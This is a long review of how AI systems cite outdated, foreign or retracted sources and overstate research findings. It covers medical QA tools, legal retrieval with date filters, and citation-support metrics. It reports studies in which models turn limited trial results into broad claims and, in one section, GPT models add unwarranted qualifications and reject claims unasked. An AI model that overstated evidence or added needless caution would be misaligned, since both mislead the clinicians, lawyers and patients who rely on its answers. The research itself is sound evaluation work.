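*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early evaluations, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations. The tool performed best on structured questions based on guidelines, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. This is encouraging for questions that a single current guideline can settle, but it doesn't show how often the tool's citations were outdated.

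In the largest comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models that could search the web (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). In 1,156 blinded comparisons, 149 physicians judged which of two answers was better on five criteria, including accuracy and source quality.

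OpenEvidence came first on all five. Its largest lead was on source quality, where its wins exceeded its losses by 39 percentage points. But the physicians were asked which answer had "more authoritative source material", not which had more current sources. In the main analysis they saw the answers without citations, so they could judge the sources only from the text. Results were similar for another group of physicians who saw the citations. OpenEvidence itself ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it.

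A specialist who noticed outdated advice could have marked the answer down for accuracy, but the ratings would not show why. The paper's picture of the rating screen shows two answers about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, both of which attribute their schedule to the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery. One has tests every three months in the first year, every six months in the second, and annually after that. The other has tests every three to six months in the first year and annually after that. Neither gives the year of the guidance, so a physician reading them could not tell whether they came from different editions or one was wrong. Feng and colleagues have published their questions and answers, so someone could now look up the editions.

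Other comparisons put general models ahead. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, the preprint of a comparison later published in *Nature Medicine*. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded study at several centers, ChatGPT-5 Thinking outscored OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in the EU. Simon Spichak, who reported for the medical publisher JMIR on the dispute over the general models' lead, points to a lack of independent evaluations.

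The dispute is about which kind of tool gives better answers overall, and an overall score does not measure how often a tool cited a guideline that had already been replaced.

### Guidelines for another country or another patient

The Korean obesity guidelines also show why the country matters. A BMI of 27 counted as obesity under the 2022 Korean definition, but doctors in the United States ordinarily use a threshold of 30. An answer that cited the Korean guideline to an American patient would be wrong for that patient even if it described the guideline accurately.

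There is little evidence on how often AI systems base medical answers on guidelines that are outdated or meant for elsewhere. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a product review by a librarian and a graduate student library assistant at the University of Toronto, reports that the AI tool of the same name often answers as if its user practices in the United States. Canadian clinicians can use it for free, but they have to say they aren't American to get answers better suited to Canada.

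Martyniuk and McNeil twice ran the same query about cervical screening guidelines for patients aged 18 to 30. In April 2026, 12 of the 13 references were American, and in May, 19 of 23 were. In the matching article from UpToDate, an established reference work written by physicians, 50 of the 74 references were also American.

These shares suggest an American default, but they are not error rates. Much medical research comes from the United States, and an American trial may well apply in Toronto. A screening guideline is different, because it sets out who should be tested, and how often, within a particular health system. Martyniuk and McNeil did not separate guidelines from other references, or report whether the answer recommended a schedule that would be wrong in Canada. Their query also named no country. As with the legal questions that left out the jurisdiction, a tool could ask which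 country the user means, or state which country its answer covers.

The closest test of whether models apply advice to the wrong patient groups is a small part of DriftMedQA. In 22 of the 195 recommendations, Wu and colleagues altered the patients or circumstances to which the advice applied. For example, they might change "adults aged <60 years" to "adults aged <70 years", or narrow advice for all patients to those at high risk. Models had to notice the change. The test does not cover the more familiar danger that a system leaves the guideline's wording intact but applies it to someone outside the intended group, such as a child or a pregnant woman.

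Mistral's answer about probiotics may contain an error of this kind as well as an outdated source. In 2023 the Cochrane reviewers stressed the need for better evidence, particularly on extremely premature and extremely small babies. Mistral cited the 2014 review and recommended probiotics for very premature and low-birth-weight babies as a single group.

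## Are preliminary, narrow or retracted findings presented as settled?

A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide compared two weekly doses with a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. According to the abstract, over 26 weeks the drug "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" (control of blood sugar) but had no effect on body mass index. A summary of the abstract by the language model LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with the disease. Both sentences appear in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025).

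It takes four changes to get from the first sentence to the second:

1. Leave out the doses and the 26 weeks. The sentence now covers any dose for any length of time.
2. Change "was superior" to "is superior". The result of one trial becomes a standing fact about the drug.
3. Replace "superior to placebo" with "effective". Beating a placebo is a low bar, and a reader may now assume that the drug compares well with other treatments.
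4. Add "safe" and "treatment option". The original conclusion did not mention safety, and the sentence now sounds like advice.

AI-generated answers can also drop other limits on a finding. "May reduce" can become "reduces", a result for a subgroup can become a result for everyone, and an association can become a cause. In a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, each healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk.

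Unlike the old section 574b, the dulaglutide abstract states its own limits. A strict comparison would therefore show that the abstract does not support the summary, which makes this an error of support as well as scope.

### How often summaries drop the limits

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarize 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones. Some of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. Two rounds of testing between early 2024 and March 2025 produced 4,900 summaries. The models were given the text and did not have to cite anything.

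The researchers called a conclusion "generalized" if it recommended an action, put a past result in the present tense, or used a *generic*, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most" ("statins reduce cardiovascular events"). Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one.

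| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Newer models tended to do worse. The cleanest comparison is between the two LLaMA models, which were run in the same way and with the same randomness setting. Most of the other newer models were used through public websites, where that setting is unknown. The setting matters because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at the least random setting than at the usual one. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception to the trend, producing fewer generalized summaries than GPT-4 Turbo.

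Claude was the exception, as none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. This is convincing for Claude 2 but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It produced 40 generalized summaries, only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference from the abstracts was barely significant. The number of generalized summaries also doubled from the oldest Claude version to the newest.

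The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

Medical experts had also summarized the 100 full articles for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes a difference seem larger than it is. LLaMA 3.3's odds ratio against the abstracts was 39, for example, but its share of generalized medical summaries was only about four and a half times that of the abstracts. The experts were also doctors writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated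 more.

The researchers checked whether each summary was worded more broadly than its source, but not whether the evidence justified the broader wording. A harmless change from "was" to "is" counts as much as an unfounded recommendation, so none of these figures shows how many summaries were misleading.

The comparison also treats the original text as correct, but abstracts can overstate results too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, so a system that reads only abstracts could be overconfident even when it repeats them accurately. Machine learning abstracts may also be getting bolder. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23%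 less frequent in them after language models came into wide use.

### Cited reports by 2026 systems

No one appears to have directly replicated the 2025 study on 2026 models. The nearest test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), covers a harder task, in which a system searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. The paper uses "smoothing" for conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant.

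Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. One AI agent then searches all the cited documents for evidence in favor of each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model judge weighs both and gives the conclusion a score from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading. These are the results on the largest of their four sets of research questions:

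| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Here, both Claude models overstated about twice as many conclusions as the GPT models did. The tasks are too different to say that Claude has become worse, but advice from 2025 to use Claude for summaries may not apply to research reports.

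The percentages are probably less exact than they look. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions, the first agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The two also disagreed with each other fairly often. Some of the smoothing was not a matter of scope, because the conclusions combined separate findings that nobody had tested together. Other conclusions did extend a narrow result. One was that a type of image model needs "substantially fewer parameters", but the cited evidence showed an advantage only in particular comparisons.

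One likely cause is that the systems open few of the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which leaves little room for a study's limitations.

The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone helped much less. This instruction was more specific than the one that backfired in 2025, and it worked best when the model had the text describing the limits it was supposed to report.

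Models can also make the opposite mistake and add unnecessary qualifications. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT models from GPT-5.5 on added clearly more qualifications with no basis in the paragraph. GPT-6 Astra also rejected about 8% of the original claims as false or unproven. Two PhD students who checked its revisions against the full papers found most of those rejections justified but most of the extra qualifications redundant. When the researchers asked the models only to polish the paragraphs, the effect disappeared.

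This habit of adding caution might help explain the low smoothing scores of the GPT-5.6 models, though nobody has tested that. General caution does not replace a specific limit that a summary has left out. Adding "more research is needed" to the dulaglutide summary would not tell the reader that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

### Do models read broad statements too broadly?

Peters and Chin-Yee most often saw quantified statements changed to generics. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) later studied how models interpret such statements. In *Generics in science communication*, they showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion came in three versions: a generic, a past-tense statement and a hedged one. The people and models rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from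 "only to the people studied" to "all people".

Compared with laypeople, biomedical researchers rated the generics 0.48 points lower and psychologists 0.32 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. Both models also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did. Putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered the two expert groups' ratings more than laypeople's, and it affected the models' ratings less.

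When asked how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of laypeople and 3% of those with graduate degrees. DeepSeek chose it in 4% of responses and usually chose "this study suggests" instead.

There is a good case for the models' broad reading, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. One of the 18 conclusions was that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, and a model trained on many statin studies has reason to apply it widely. But Peters and colleagues argue that the published literature underreports null results, that models may not correct for this, and that even a robust average effect can hide differences between people.

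The objection is partly valid as a criticism of the ratings, since the study did not separate how broad a sentence sounds from how widely the reader believes the finding applies. It is weaker as a defense of the citations. If a model's claim that statins work is based on wider evidence, the model should cite that evidence, such as a systematic review. Citing one trial in middle-aged men for a claim about everyone still applies the trial outside its scope, even if the claim is true.

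### One trial counted twice

A finding can also look more settled than it is when several papers report the same trial. After the main report, separate papers may cover side effects, subgroups or longer follow-up. An answer can cite three of these papers accurately and still rely on a single trial.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models account for papers that come from the same study. In one example, about the migraine drug erenumab, a trial called STRIVE produced a main report and a later analysis, while ARISE was a separate trial. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the main STRIVE report and asked which of the other two papers came from an independent study. It correctly chose ARISE in all ten runs. In a separate task, they asked it to weigh the evidence for the drug using the main report and the later STRIVE analysis. It marked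 the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five runs.

The same thing happened with two other treatments, for asthma and kidney disease. GPT-5.5 recognized exact repeats as duplicates every time, so it was not simply counting documents. When asked directly, it could identify which papers shared a trial, but it did not account for this overlap when judging the evidence.

In two further examples, instructing GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial reduced the error from four runs in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trials. The instruction did not help two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B.

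GPT-5.5 did better when the evidence came from different patients than those in the claim. In one case, the claim concerned the cancer drug olaparib as maintenance after first-line treatment, but the added passage reported a benefit after relapse. The model correctly disregarded that passage, as it did in two similar cases. The researchers chose all 14 examples by hand and supplied the papers, so the results show that these behaviors occur, but not how often they affect answers when a model finds its own citations.

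### Do models know which papers journals have retracted?

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws the findings as evidence. An answer can still properly cite the paper, for instance to explain the history of a fraud, but it should mention the retraction.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models, without internet access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. The papers had attracted unusual attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models' explanations, when detailed, were usually wrong. For example, Gemma identified a superconductivity paper as retracted but gave data fabrication as the reason, which the passages Thelwall quotes from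 the journal's notice do not mention.

The prompt's instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" may have lowered these scores. The models often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, so they may have been able to identify more retractions than they reported. Still, the conditions are much the same when someone pastes an abstract into a chatbot.

Among tens of thousands of full articles that journals had not retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction only about once in 900 answers. The collection also happened to include three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in the title, and the models recognized these in eight of nine cases. Models evidently identify retractions much better from a visible label than from memory.

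These results do not apply to systems that can look up a paper's status online. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) cites two 2025 studies of more familiar chatbots. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality assessments of 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise under suspicion, and never mentioned the problems. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. Chauhan does not say whether those models could search the web. Retracted papers also remain in training data, which is one reason a model may repeat their findings without citing them.

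### A score for citing retracted papers

Chauhan proposes a *retraction-aware score* for AI systems that write about science:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all citations used as support})}$$

Suppose an answer supports its claims with 20 citations, one of them to a retracted paper presented as valid. The score is $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$. If the answer includes a warning about the retraction, the score is 1. Citations that only give background do not count in the denominator, so adding irrelevant references can't raise the score. The maximum in the formula prevents division by zero, so an answer with no citations also scores 1.

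Crossref, which registers papers, and the Retraction Watch database provide the necessary data. Chauhan has not yet used the score to test a system.

A score based on the share of citations that have not been retracted would reveal very little on ordinary questions, because retracted papers are a tiny part of the literature. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from a database such as PubMed may often score about 0.998 without checking for retractions. At that rate, one citation in 500 would be to a retracted paper, or about one answer in 50 if each answer had ten citations. A system that always checked could beat one that never checked by only 0.002. The score becomes useful on contested topics or those with a history of fraud, where retracted papers are more common, so test questions would have to come from those areas.

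Even then, the score weights all supporting citations equally. An answer whose main conclusion depends on a retracted trial gets the same 0.95 as one that cites the trial for a minor detail. It would be useful to report separately how many answers would change if the retracted paper were removed.

The score also doesn't account for preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. An answer could present ten preprints as established findings and still score 1. The smoothing score might not detect this either, because it compares claims with the text of the cited documents, and a preprint's text can fully support a claim that no reviewer has checked. None of the studies described here measured how often AI systems cite preprints without identifying them as preprints. Anyone who measures this will need to record dates, because a preprint may later appear in a journal, as the comparison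 of medical AI tools by Vishwanath and colleagues did.

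## Why does this happen, and what prevents it?

Suppose the German tenant types, "My landlord says I can't object to his notice by email. Is he right?" A typical RAG system searches for documents, sometimes has a language model rerank them, and writes its answer from the top few. The old wording of section 574b can pass through every step, because none of them checks when or where a text applies.

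### The notice is in another document

When a legislature repeals a statute or a journal retracts a paper, it does so in a new document, and existing copies of the original don't change. As de Martim points out in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), an amending act typically states only the new wording, so anyone who wants the law as of a past date has to apply the amendments one after another.

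*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measures how often public datasets used to train language models are missing later corrections. The study covers retracted papers and official corrections to EU law and Internet standards. Unlike an amendment, an official correction fixes a mistake in the published text, but it creates the same problem. The faulty original stays online, so an answer that repeats the mistake will match it when someone checks.

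| Material | What Gracia searched for | What turned up |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | 2,082 corrected passages in EurlexResources, a legal training dataset | 1,989 (95.5%) with the error still in place |
| EU law | 1,764 corrected passages in FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages | at least 124 (7%) copied with the error |
| Internet standards | 2,321 corrected passages in a sample of FineWeb, another web collection | 60 (2.6%) copied with the error |
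| Science | 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of research papers | about 12,200 (32%) |

In a sample of 145 retracted papers from peS2o, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. The share of retracted papers that turned up was higher in health and biology, at 48%.

The 95.5% is less surprising than it looks because EurlexResources holds EU acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrections in the files checked. The figure also leaves out the 30% of corrections that a text search could not test. Many of the errors are minor, but 46 of a random 100 changed something important, or 20 excluding changes to a provision's scope. For example, the French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of the correct two. The figure for Internet standards is fragile because a stricter rule about dates reduces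 the 60 cases to two.

Gracia registered the method and predictions for each step in advance, but for three steps the public timestamp came a few minutes after the first results. Several quality checks failed, and the study reports each failure. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying. Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

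Missing corrections don't necessarily cause wrong answers. Gracia asked five open-weight models 59 closed-book questions about serious errors in EU law. Of the 295 answers, 57% gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected wording, and only one was a form of "I don't know." Among the answers that gave one of the two wordings, 45% gave the erroneous one, which is close to chance. Gracia also compared a legal model trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. The legal model was no more likely to favor the erroneous wording, so the study doesn't show that the dataset caused the wrong answers.

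### The question has no date or place

The tenant's message doesn't include a date or a country. If it is in German, a system might reasonably guess Germany, but the tenant could live in Austria.

A missing date is easier to overlook, because software tends to fill in today's. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (De Martim, 2025) specifies functions that let a language model query a database of dated laws. If a call for the valid version of a provision omits the date, the function uses the current time. This default is right for most questions, including the tenant's if the email is recent, but it would be wrong if the tenant asked in 2026 about an objection emailed in November 2024.

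The tests of date-filtered retrieval don't cover undated questions. Every question in the German benchmark by Prior and colleagues contains a date, as does every scored question in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, the French tax benchmark.

### Old and new versions look alike

Many search systems convert the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank the passages by how closely the lists match. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

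$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ is the embedding of the question and $\mathbf{d}$ that of the passage. Nothing in the formula represents the period in which a passage applies. A date in the text does affect the embedding, but only as a few more words.

Article 219 of the main French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate tax. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and has been 25% since 2022. Successive versions of an article often differ only in a figure like this, so their embeddings are nearly the same. The article number doesn't distinguish them either, because it is the same in every version. The code has 3,696 articles in 21,040 versions, and the article on tax-exempt income alone has 94.

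A search can't return the 2018 version from a collection that contains only current law, but adding every version means the search has to pick the right one from several near-copies. De Martim gives the example of someone who asks whether the Brazilian constitution recognized a right to housing in 1999. It did not, since an amendment added housing to the list of social rights in Article 6 in 2000. The question contains the word "housing", so the search probably favors the later versions that also contain it, which are the wrong ones for 1999.

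### Does the ranking model favor recent dates?

Some systems use a language model to improve the order of search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a date alone can change that order in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* They had seven models from 2023 and 2024 rank up to 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two standard collections of web searches.

The researchers then added an invented publication date to every passage and changed nothing else. The passage in 100th place got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the passage in first place got 1926. When the models ranked the dated list, the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and collection, and one passage moved 95 places.

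Ranking by date alone would have made the top ten about 90 years newer, so content still mattered far more than date. Even the small shift may be partly an artifact, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates and any reshuffling would make them newer on average. Fang and colleagues describe no control run in which every passage had the same date, so it is unclear how much the order would have changed without different dates.

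They also gave four of the models pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. After a model chose one, the researchers dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, then asked again. On average, LLaMA3-8B switched in 25% of pairs and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. This test also lacks a control, because the researchers never gave the recent date to the passage the model already preferred. Adding any text at all may have caused some of the switches, so 25% is an upper limit on the effect of recency for LLaMA3-8B.

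Favoring recent pages is often sensible in a general web search. It would help the tenant, who needs the newer text, but hurt a driver who asks about a March 2017 blood test, before the police gained the power to order one themselves.

### Does memory override the retrieved text?

A model may be given the right text and still answer from its training. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Huang and colleagues tested models on Chinese cases and found a bias toward newer law, which more reasoning did not reliably reduce. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-30B lowered its old-law score from 0.29 to 0.02. But these tests were closed-book, so the models had no retrieved text to override.

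Models usually follow the right version when they receive it. In the French benchmark, eleven models averaged 3% when given the current version of the right article and 99% when given the version for the relevant date. However, the benchmark included only questions that none of the models could answer from memory. Most concern obscure figures, so the models had little prior knowledge that could conflict with the retrieved text. They might be less likely to follow a text that contradicts a well-known figure, such as the 25% corporate tax rate.

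In another test, closer to this problem, Gracia gave the five models the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side and asked them to choose the one that applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labeled each passage with its date and marked it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so 65% of the time.

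The labels also helped when a model had earlier given the erroneous version from memory. In those cases, the models chose the corrected version 91% of the time with labels and 48% without, so the missing label seems to have mattered much more than any memory of the erroneous version. However, the labels made the test easy, since the word "corrigendum" (the EU's term for a correction) almost tells the model which version to choose.

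### Filtering by date

A date filter needs the dates when each version $v$ of a provision came into force ($s_v$) and ceased to be in force ($e_v$). For a case governed by the law in force on date $t$, the filter keeps only the versions for which $s_v \le t < e_v$. For an objection on 20 February 2025, it keeps the version of section 574b that took effect on 1 January 2025 and removes the earlier one.

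The filter can run before or after the search. Prior and colleagues filter first, so the search never ranks old and new versions against each other. The French system first searches an index with three versions of each article (the first, a middle one and the last) and uses the results only to identify the relevant articles. It then fetches the version of each article that was in force on the date in question. Both designs use similarity to find the relevant provision and recorded dates to select the version.

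Both designs greatly improved results on their own tests. However, 84% of the French questions gave the article number, which made the search easier than it would often be in practice. The company behind the French system has not released its search component, so other researchers can check the system's answers but can't rerun the system.

### Versioned databases with fixed lookup rules

De Martim builds the same idea into a knowledge graph, a database of entries and the links between them. Each article has one permanent entry with links to all its versions. Each version in turn has links to the act that created it and, if it is no longer in force, to the act that ended it. The language model can't write its own database queries and has to use a fixed set of functions. To find the text of Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution on 20 May 2001, the model takes three steps:

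1. It asks which entry "Article 6" refers to, and receives a ranked list of candidates with confidence scores.
2. It requests the version of that entry valid on 20 May 2001.
3. It retrieves the text of that version.

Only the first step involves guesswork. After that, the same request to the same database always returns the same text. The list returned for May 2001 includes the right to housing, which is missing from the list for 1999. A log records each step, so a lawyer can check which entry and date the model used.

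The database also records when a rule was in effect separately from when the official record showed it. With the EU corrections, this could let a system give the corrected text and also explain what someone reading the directive before the correction would have seen.

De Martim's paper specifies the design but reports no test of how well it works. The lookup also depends on complete data. If someone forgot to enter the 2000 amendment, the database would consistently return the wrong text for 2001.

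### Status labels

A filter based on versions of the text can't detect a change in the law that leaves the wording intact. The clause on the presumption of innocence in the Brazilian constitution has read the same since 1988, but de Martim describes changes in its meaning. Rulings in 1991 and 2016 allowed a prison sentence to begin after a conviction on appeal, while rulings in 2009 and 2019 required a final judgment first. Filtering by date would return the same clause for 2012 and 2017, although the law was different.

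A system has to link each source to later events that affect it in order to catch such changes. Citators do this for court decisions. Crossref provides similar data for retractions, the RFC Editor publishes corrections to Internet standards in machine-readable form, and the EU's legal database links acts to their corrections. A system can check each retrieved document against these records before the model writes its answer.

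When a document is no longer in force, the system can remove it, replace it or add a warning. In Gracia's labeling test, larger models used the labels almost every time, which supports adding a warning, at least for those models. Removing only the citation is risky because the claim may stay in the answer, as seems to have happened in Westlaw's tool in 2024.

### Asking for the missing fact

When the user leaves out the date or place, the simplest fix is to ask for it. De Martim's design already lets the model ask for clarification when it's unclear which provision the user means, and it could do the same for dates.

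A versioned database could also help a system avoid needless questions. If section 574b had kept the same wording for twenty years, it would not matter when the tenant sent the email. Since the wording changed in January 2025, the system should ask when the tenant objected. "When did this happen?" would be too vague, because the tenant might reply with the date of the landlord's notice. If the system can't ask, it can give both answers with their dates.

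Questions about place need the same care. Linna and Linna explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) that which country's courts can hear a dispute and which country's law governs it are separate questions. Someone who names the country where they plan to sue may not have named the country whose law applies.

### Which date governs?

The tenancy question from Prior and colleagues contains two dates, the day the landlord gave notice and the day the tenant objected. A filter could use either one because the same version of section 574b was in force on both days.

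Suppose the landlord gave notice on 20 December 2024 and the tenant objected by email on 10 January 2025. The benchmark's model answer relies on the version in force when the tenant objected, and by that reasoning the email is valid. A filter that used the notice date would retrieve the old wording, and the system would tell the tenant the objection was invalid.

The dates can also be years apart. Huang and colleagues describe a dispute about a guarantee from 2016 that reached judgment in 2023, two years after China's Civil Code took effect. Before a filter can select the right law, a person or model has to decide which event is legally decisive. Reminders about retroactivity helped several models make that decision.

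Filtering laws by the correct date can still return the wrong rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines which South Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other benefits. New revenue ceilings took effect in January 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A filter set to March 2017 returns the new ceilings, which would wrongly exclude some of these companies.

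Bae wrote the rules as a computer program and compared its results with 10,901 annual disclosures by listed companies. Adding this one transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. Bae also looked at rules in the United States and Germany, and the problem takes a different form in each:

| Rule | What goes wrong if a system uses only the text in force on the date |
|---|---|
| Korean company size, 2015 to March 2018 | It applies the new ceilings to companies that the transitional provision protects. |
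| Korean company size, from September 2025 | It applies the raised ceilings at once, although a company's status lasts for a year at a time. |
| US income tax | It may use next year's amounts, because the government issues them the autumn before. |
| Minimum treatment volumes for German hospitals | Nothing, if it reads the whole text, which lists the values for each year. |

De Martim's database can record the period a version applies to separately from the period when it is in force. This would solve the American problem but would not be enough for the Korean transition, because on the same day in 2017 some companies' status depended on the new ceilings while others kept their old status. The system would also need a record of whether the company had qualified under the old rules.

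Lawyers may also disagree about how long a transitional provision lasts or what it covers. After March 2018, it was unclear whether the protected companies could also claim a three-year grace period. The two readings gave different results for 189 annual disclosures, and 130 of these matched Bae's view that the companies could not claim it. The disclosures are evidence of how companies described their own status in practice, but they don't settle the law.

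Korea's highest courts have disagreed on a similar question. The Supreme Court held that an old transitional provision in a tax law had survived a complete revision of the law, and the Constitutional Court later found that reading unconstitutional. Before the second ruling, the most a careful system could have done was present the Supreme Court's reading as open to challenge.

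## Do the usual citation checks catch these errors?

The usual check compares a sentence in an answer with the passage it cites, and asks whether the passage supports the sentence. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, write it as

$$r_i = \text{NLI}(\text{concat}(C_i), R_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the $i$th sentence of the answer and $\text{concat}(C_i)$ is the text of all the passages it cites, joined together. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The score $r_i$ is 1 if the sentence follows from the passages and 0 if it doesn't.

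In the case of the German tenant who emailed an objection in February 2025, the sentence to check is "The tenant must object in writing" and the cited passage is the old section 574b. The sentence follows from the passage, so the citation scores 1. A correct answer that cites the new wording also scores 1. The formula has no input for the date of the email, the country, or the period when either wording was in force.

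If the system gave the same outdated advice but cited the new text, it would score 0, because the new text contradicts the advice. A system that gives outdated advice therefore gets a better citation score by citing the outdated text.

Writing the date and place into the sentence does not solve the problem. Suppose the sentence is "In Germany on 20 February 2025, a tenant had to object in writing." Neither the old wording of the law nor the new wording mentions that date, so a strict checker would reject both the outdated answer and the correct one. A lenient checker, one that treats a law as applying on whatever date the sentence gives, would accept both. To tell them apart, a checker needs the dates when each wording was in force.

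### How support became the standard

The formula comes from Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework that Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023. In the same year, Gao and colleagues used the idea in ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. ALCE's citation recall measures whether the cited passages together support each sentence, and citation precision measures whether each citation is relevant. AttrScore, also from 2023, distinguishes sources that contradict a claim from those that contain too little information to support it. AttributionBench, from 2024, tests how well automatic judges make these decisions.

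ALCE also scores whether the answer is correct. That score could catch the bad advice to the tenant if the reference answer were up to date, but it would not show that an outdated source was the cause.

Support was still the main measure of attribution in August 2025, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025). Some newer evaluations add simpler checks. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that write research reports, also tests whether each link opens and whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. A web page with the old section 574b would pass both tests.

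### SourceCheckup

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, which automatically checks medical answers against their cited sources. It generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages, UpToDate articles and a Reddit forum, and collects each model's answer and sources. It then splits the answer into statements, and GPT-4 judges whether the sources support each one. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

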